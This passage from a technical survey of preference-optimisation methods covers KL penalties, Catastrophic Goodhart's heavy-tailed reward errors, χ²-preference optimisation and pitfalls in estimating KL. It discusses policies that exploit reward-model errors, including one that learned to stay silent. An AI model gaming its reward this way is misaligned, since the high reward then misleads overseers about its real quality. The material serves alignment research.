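Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people gives it, and the remaining probability would be its chance of asking a person for help. If the plausible models include the true one, limiting KL divergence from this reference is at least as strict as setting the same limit on divergence from the people themselves. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such a model at scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

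### Rare responses with enormous rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) assumes a sound reference model and examines errors in the reward. The paper writes the reward as the true value of a response plus an error, and studies how likely very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as $t$ grows, the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a > 0$.

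Suppose rewards under the reference model have a heavy tail, exceeding $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A policy can then raise its average reward by giving responses with rewards above a high threshold $t$ a total probability of $10/t$. The table compares the resulting KL divergence with that for an exponential tail, where rewards exceed $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding $t$ | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
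|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises by about 15 in every heavy-tailed row and by about 10 in every exponential row. With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no KL divergence by shifting probability to rarer responses with more extreme rewards. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the policy's responses are on average no better than the reference model's, despite the high reward and tiny KL divergence. With a light tail, the KL divergence limits how much reward a policy can gain.

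They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without bound. Independence is essential to this result, and they think real reward models violate it.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, but one, for random token strings, was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model scored highly. The highest-scoring string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in average reward. (The paper misprints signs in both calculations, but the results are right.) The KL penalty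 would therefore have prevented this exploit.

Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that heavy optimisation against light-tailed reward models still makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward models' errors depend on quality, so that the features which earn undeserved reward also make a response worse. Light tails therefore don't guarantee a good result, even with an explicit KL penalty.

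### What carries over to DPO

Both papers study explicit KL penalties or limits in reinforcement learning. Plain DPO has neither, so the papers' positive results don't show that it is protected. The weaknesses they report are in a safeguard that DPO lacks.

The argument about imitation also applies to the reference model, because an SFT model imitates the people or models that wrote its examples. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO wouldn't change this. With Song and colleagues' penalty, their smaller policy still had a KL of 27 nats, more than the 20 nats at which Mixtral's teacher learned to stay silent. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a KL of 27 nats clearly doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

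The way an agent exploits the imitation applies less well to DPO. Reinforcement learning tries out responses and reinforces those that score well, so it can discover a strategy such as silence. DPO on stored pairs doesn't try out responses, so text outside the data gains probability only through generalisation, which may favour bad responses but doesn't search for them. Iterative DPO restores some of this search because it trains on the policy's own responses.

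The heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply to DPO's own reward. The implicit reward $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\big] = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = 1,$$

so the reference model's responses have an implicit reward above $t$ with a probability of at most $e^{-t/\beta}$. With a β of 0.1, at most two in a billion can exceed 2. The upper tail is therefore always light, however badly DPO has learned the preferences. This is little comfort, because the implicit reward can still be wrong in ways that depend on the quality of the response.

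Ranking the responses also removes extreme scores. If a reward model labels pairs for DPO, a response that wins by a million points gets the same label as one that wins by 0.1. Reward distillation trains the margin to match the difference between two scores, so it would keep the extreme value and could have the same problem.

### A stronger penalty on large ratios

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace KL with a divergence that reacts more strongly to rare responses. The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

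$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]-1\Big).$$

For the policy that gives 1% probability to a response with a reference log-probability of −50, the KL divergence is 0.44 and the χ² divergence is about $3\times10^{17}$. No realistic reward could offset a χ² penalty that large.

To turn this into a preference loss, Huang and colleagues use an earlier result by Wang and colleagues, who extended the DPO derivation to a family of divergences. If a divergence averages $f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's responses, the reward of a response at the optimum is $\beta f'(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For KL, $f'$ is a logarithm plus a constant, which gives DPO. The χ² divergence alone doesn't meet the conditions, because its optimal policy can set some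 probabilities to exactly zero. Adding the two divergences together solves this, and DPO's logarithm then becomes

$$\phi(z) = z+\log z,\qquad z=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The function φ is called the link function, and the method is χ²-preference optimisation (χPO). It replaces the implicit reward with $\beta\phi(z)$ and clips the resulting margin to a fixed range. For ratios well below 1, φ is almost the same as the logarithm. Above 1, it grows in proportion to the ratio, so a modest increase in probability produces a large reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy can make a response at most 11 times as likely as under the reference model, whereas with KL alone the factor can reach about 22,000.

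An example from the paper shows why this matters when data are scarce. The reference model gives a safe response a probability of one half and two rare responses a probability of $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, and the rare ones have rewards of 1 and 0. The data may contain neither rare response, so the learner may guess wrongly which is better. With 1,000 pairs and a β of 0.05, DPO gives the zero-reward response a probability of about 96% after a wrong guess, while χPO gives it about 1% at most.

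The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi^*$ and bounds how much less true reward it earns. Ignoring constants and the size of the reward range, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C^{\pi^*}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\Big[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The data only have to cover the policy used for comparison. DPO's guarantee needs coverage of every candidate policy. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding a likelihood term to DPO doesn't give this kind of guarantee in general.

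The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the response pairs come from the reference model, and that the candidate policies include the optimal one. It also assumes a limit on the difference in implicit reward between any two responses, including responses absent from the data. The theorem depends heavily on this last assumption because the loss is computed only on responses in the data.

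In the first section's worked example, the log-ratios were +3 and −3, and the DPO loss stayed at 0.44 when both fell by 10. Without clipping, the χPO loss rises from 0.07 to 0.44 for the same fall, because the preferred response loses its large ratio. But if both log-ratios fall by another 10, the χPO loss hardly changes, because φ is now close to a logarithm for both responses. The loss also does not measure where the lost probability has gone.

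Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline's, and the table gives win rates averaged over three random seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

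At the usual setting, a β of 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO did equally well. χPO did far better with long training and a small β, and it also kept the KL lower. This is partly expected, because χPO adds a second penalty and so constrains the policy more than DPO does at the same β. The results show that χPO tolerates these harsher settings better, but not that its best policy is better than DPO's. They cover one small model and one task, and win rates are a poor measure of rare failures.

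χPO also depends on the reference model's probabilities. If the reference mistakenly gives a harmful behaviour a probability of one in a billion, a limit of 11 on the ratio keeps it very rare, whereas a policy could make it almost certain for a KL of 21 nats. But if the mistaken probability is 1%, the same limit allows 11%. A stricter divergence therefore helps most when the reference model's error is a tiny leftover probability, as in the theorem by Cohen and colleagues. It can't correct a reference model that often behaves badly.

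### Errors in measuring KL

The examples so far use exact KL values, but for real language models the KL is estimated by averaging the log-ratio over sampled responses. This estimate is correct on average, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) warn in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that it varies a lot and can be negative, which a true KL never is.

Both problems occur in the example with one harmful response in a hundred. A batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case the estimated KL is −0.01. The estimate is 0.44 if the batch contains one harmful response and 0.90 if it contains two. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true value would take about 10,000 responses to that one prompt.

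A popular alternative, due to John Schulman, adds a correction to each log-ratio:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} - 1.$$

This estimator is also correct on average and is never negative. However, Amini and colleagues show that its variance is not necessarily lower and can be unbounded. In the example, it lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%. A batch without the harmful response would now give an estimate of almost exactly zero, which is just as wrong as a negative number but looks more trustworthy.

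Amini and colleagues propose sampling text as before but computing the exact KL between the two models' next-token predictions at each position. The models already produce these predictions, so the method needs no extra samples, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average. In their tests on a fine-tuned GPT-2 model, it gave the most stable KL estimates of the methods they compared. It can detect a harmful response that no sample contains if the probability of the response's first token has changed a lot. If the big changes come later in the response, the estimate misses them unless a sample contains the tokens that lead up to them.

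Even a correct estimate of KL can give the wrong gradient when differentiated. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating Schulman's estimate gives, on average, the gradient of forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, instead of reverse KL. (They use the opposite names.) In their small test problems, training with this gradient led to a different policy from the one that maximises the intended objective.

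This mistake matters for rare responses because forward KL doesn't depend on how unlikely the new text was under the reference model. In the example, forward KL is only 0.01 nats.

Tang and Munos point to several open-source training libraries that may be affected, as well as the published pseudocode for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. They also find that many implementations treat each token separately, ignoring its effect on later tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested the estimators on short binary sequences, where the exact gradient is known. The simple log-ratio gave an unbiased gradient when it was part of the reward, but not when it was a term in the loss. Schulman's estimate gave a biased gradient in both places. The stop-gradient formula that Song and colleagues added to DPO avoids these errors.

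### What a KL limit still does well

An exact KL limit bounds how often a policy can misbehave. Let $q$ be the total probability that the reference model gives to responses showing a particular bad behaviour. The table gives the highest probability that a policy can give those responses on a single prompt without exceeding a KL limit.

| Reference probability $q$ | KL limit 0.1 | KL limit 1 | KL limit 10 |
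|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 0.000001 | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| $e^{-50}$ | 0.23% | 2.2% | 21% |

If a behaviour has a very small probability $q$ under the reference model, the highest probability the policy can give it is roughly the KL limit divided by $-\log q$. The limit therefore works best against text that is extremely unlikely under the reference model. With a KL limit of 10 nats, a string of random tokens with a reference log-probability of −500 can't make up more than about 2% of the policy's output. This explains why even a modest KL penalty works so well at keeping text readable.

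If the reference model gives a behaviour zero probability, any policy with a finite KL divergence from it must do the same. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with total variation distance, which measures only how much probability has moved. A 1% limit on that distance lets a policy give 1% probability to any response, even one that was impossible under the reference model. They prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the reward gain probability, which is the wrong result when the reward is flawed.

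The guarantee is weaker for fluent but harmful text, which a language model may produce with a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million. At a KL limit of 1 nat, such text could still appear in about a tenth to a fifth of the answers to a prompt. To use the bound, a developer also has to know $q$, and finding a one-in-a-million behaviour by sampling the reference model would take millions of responses to each prompt.
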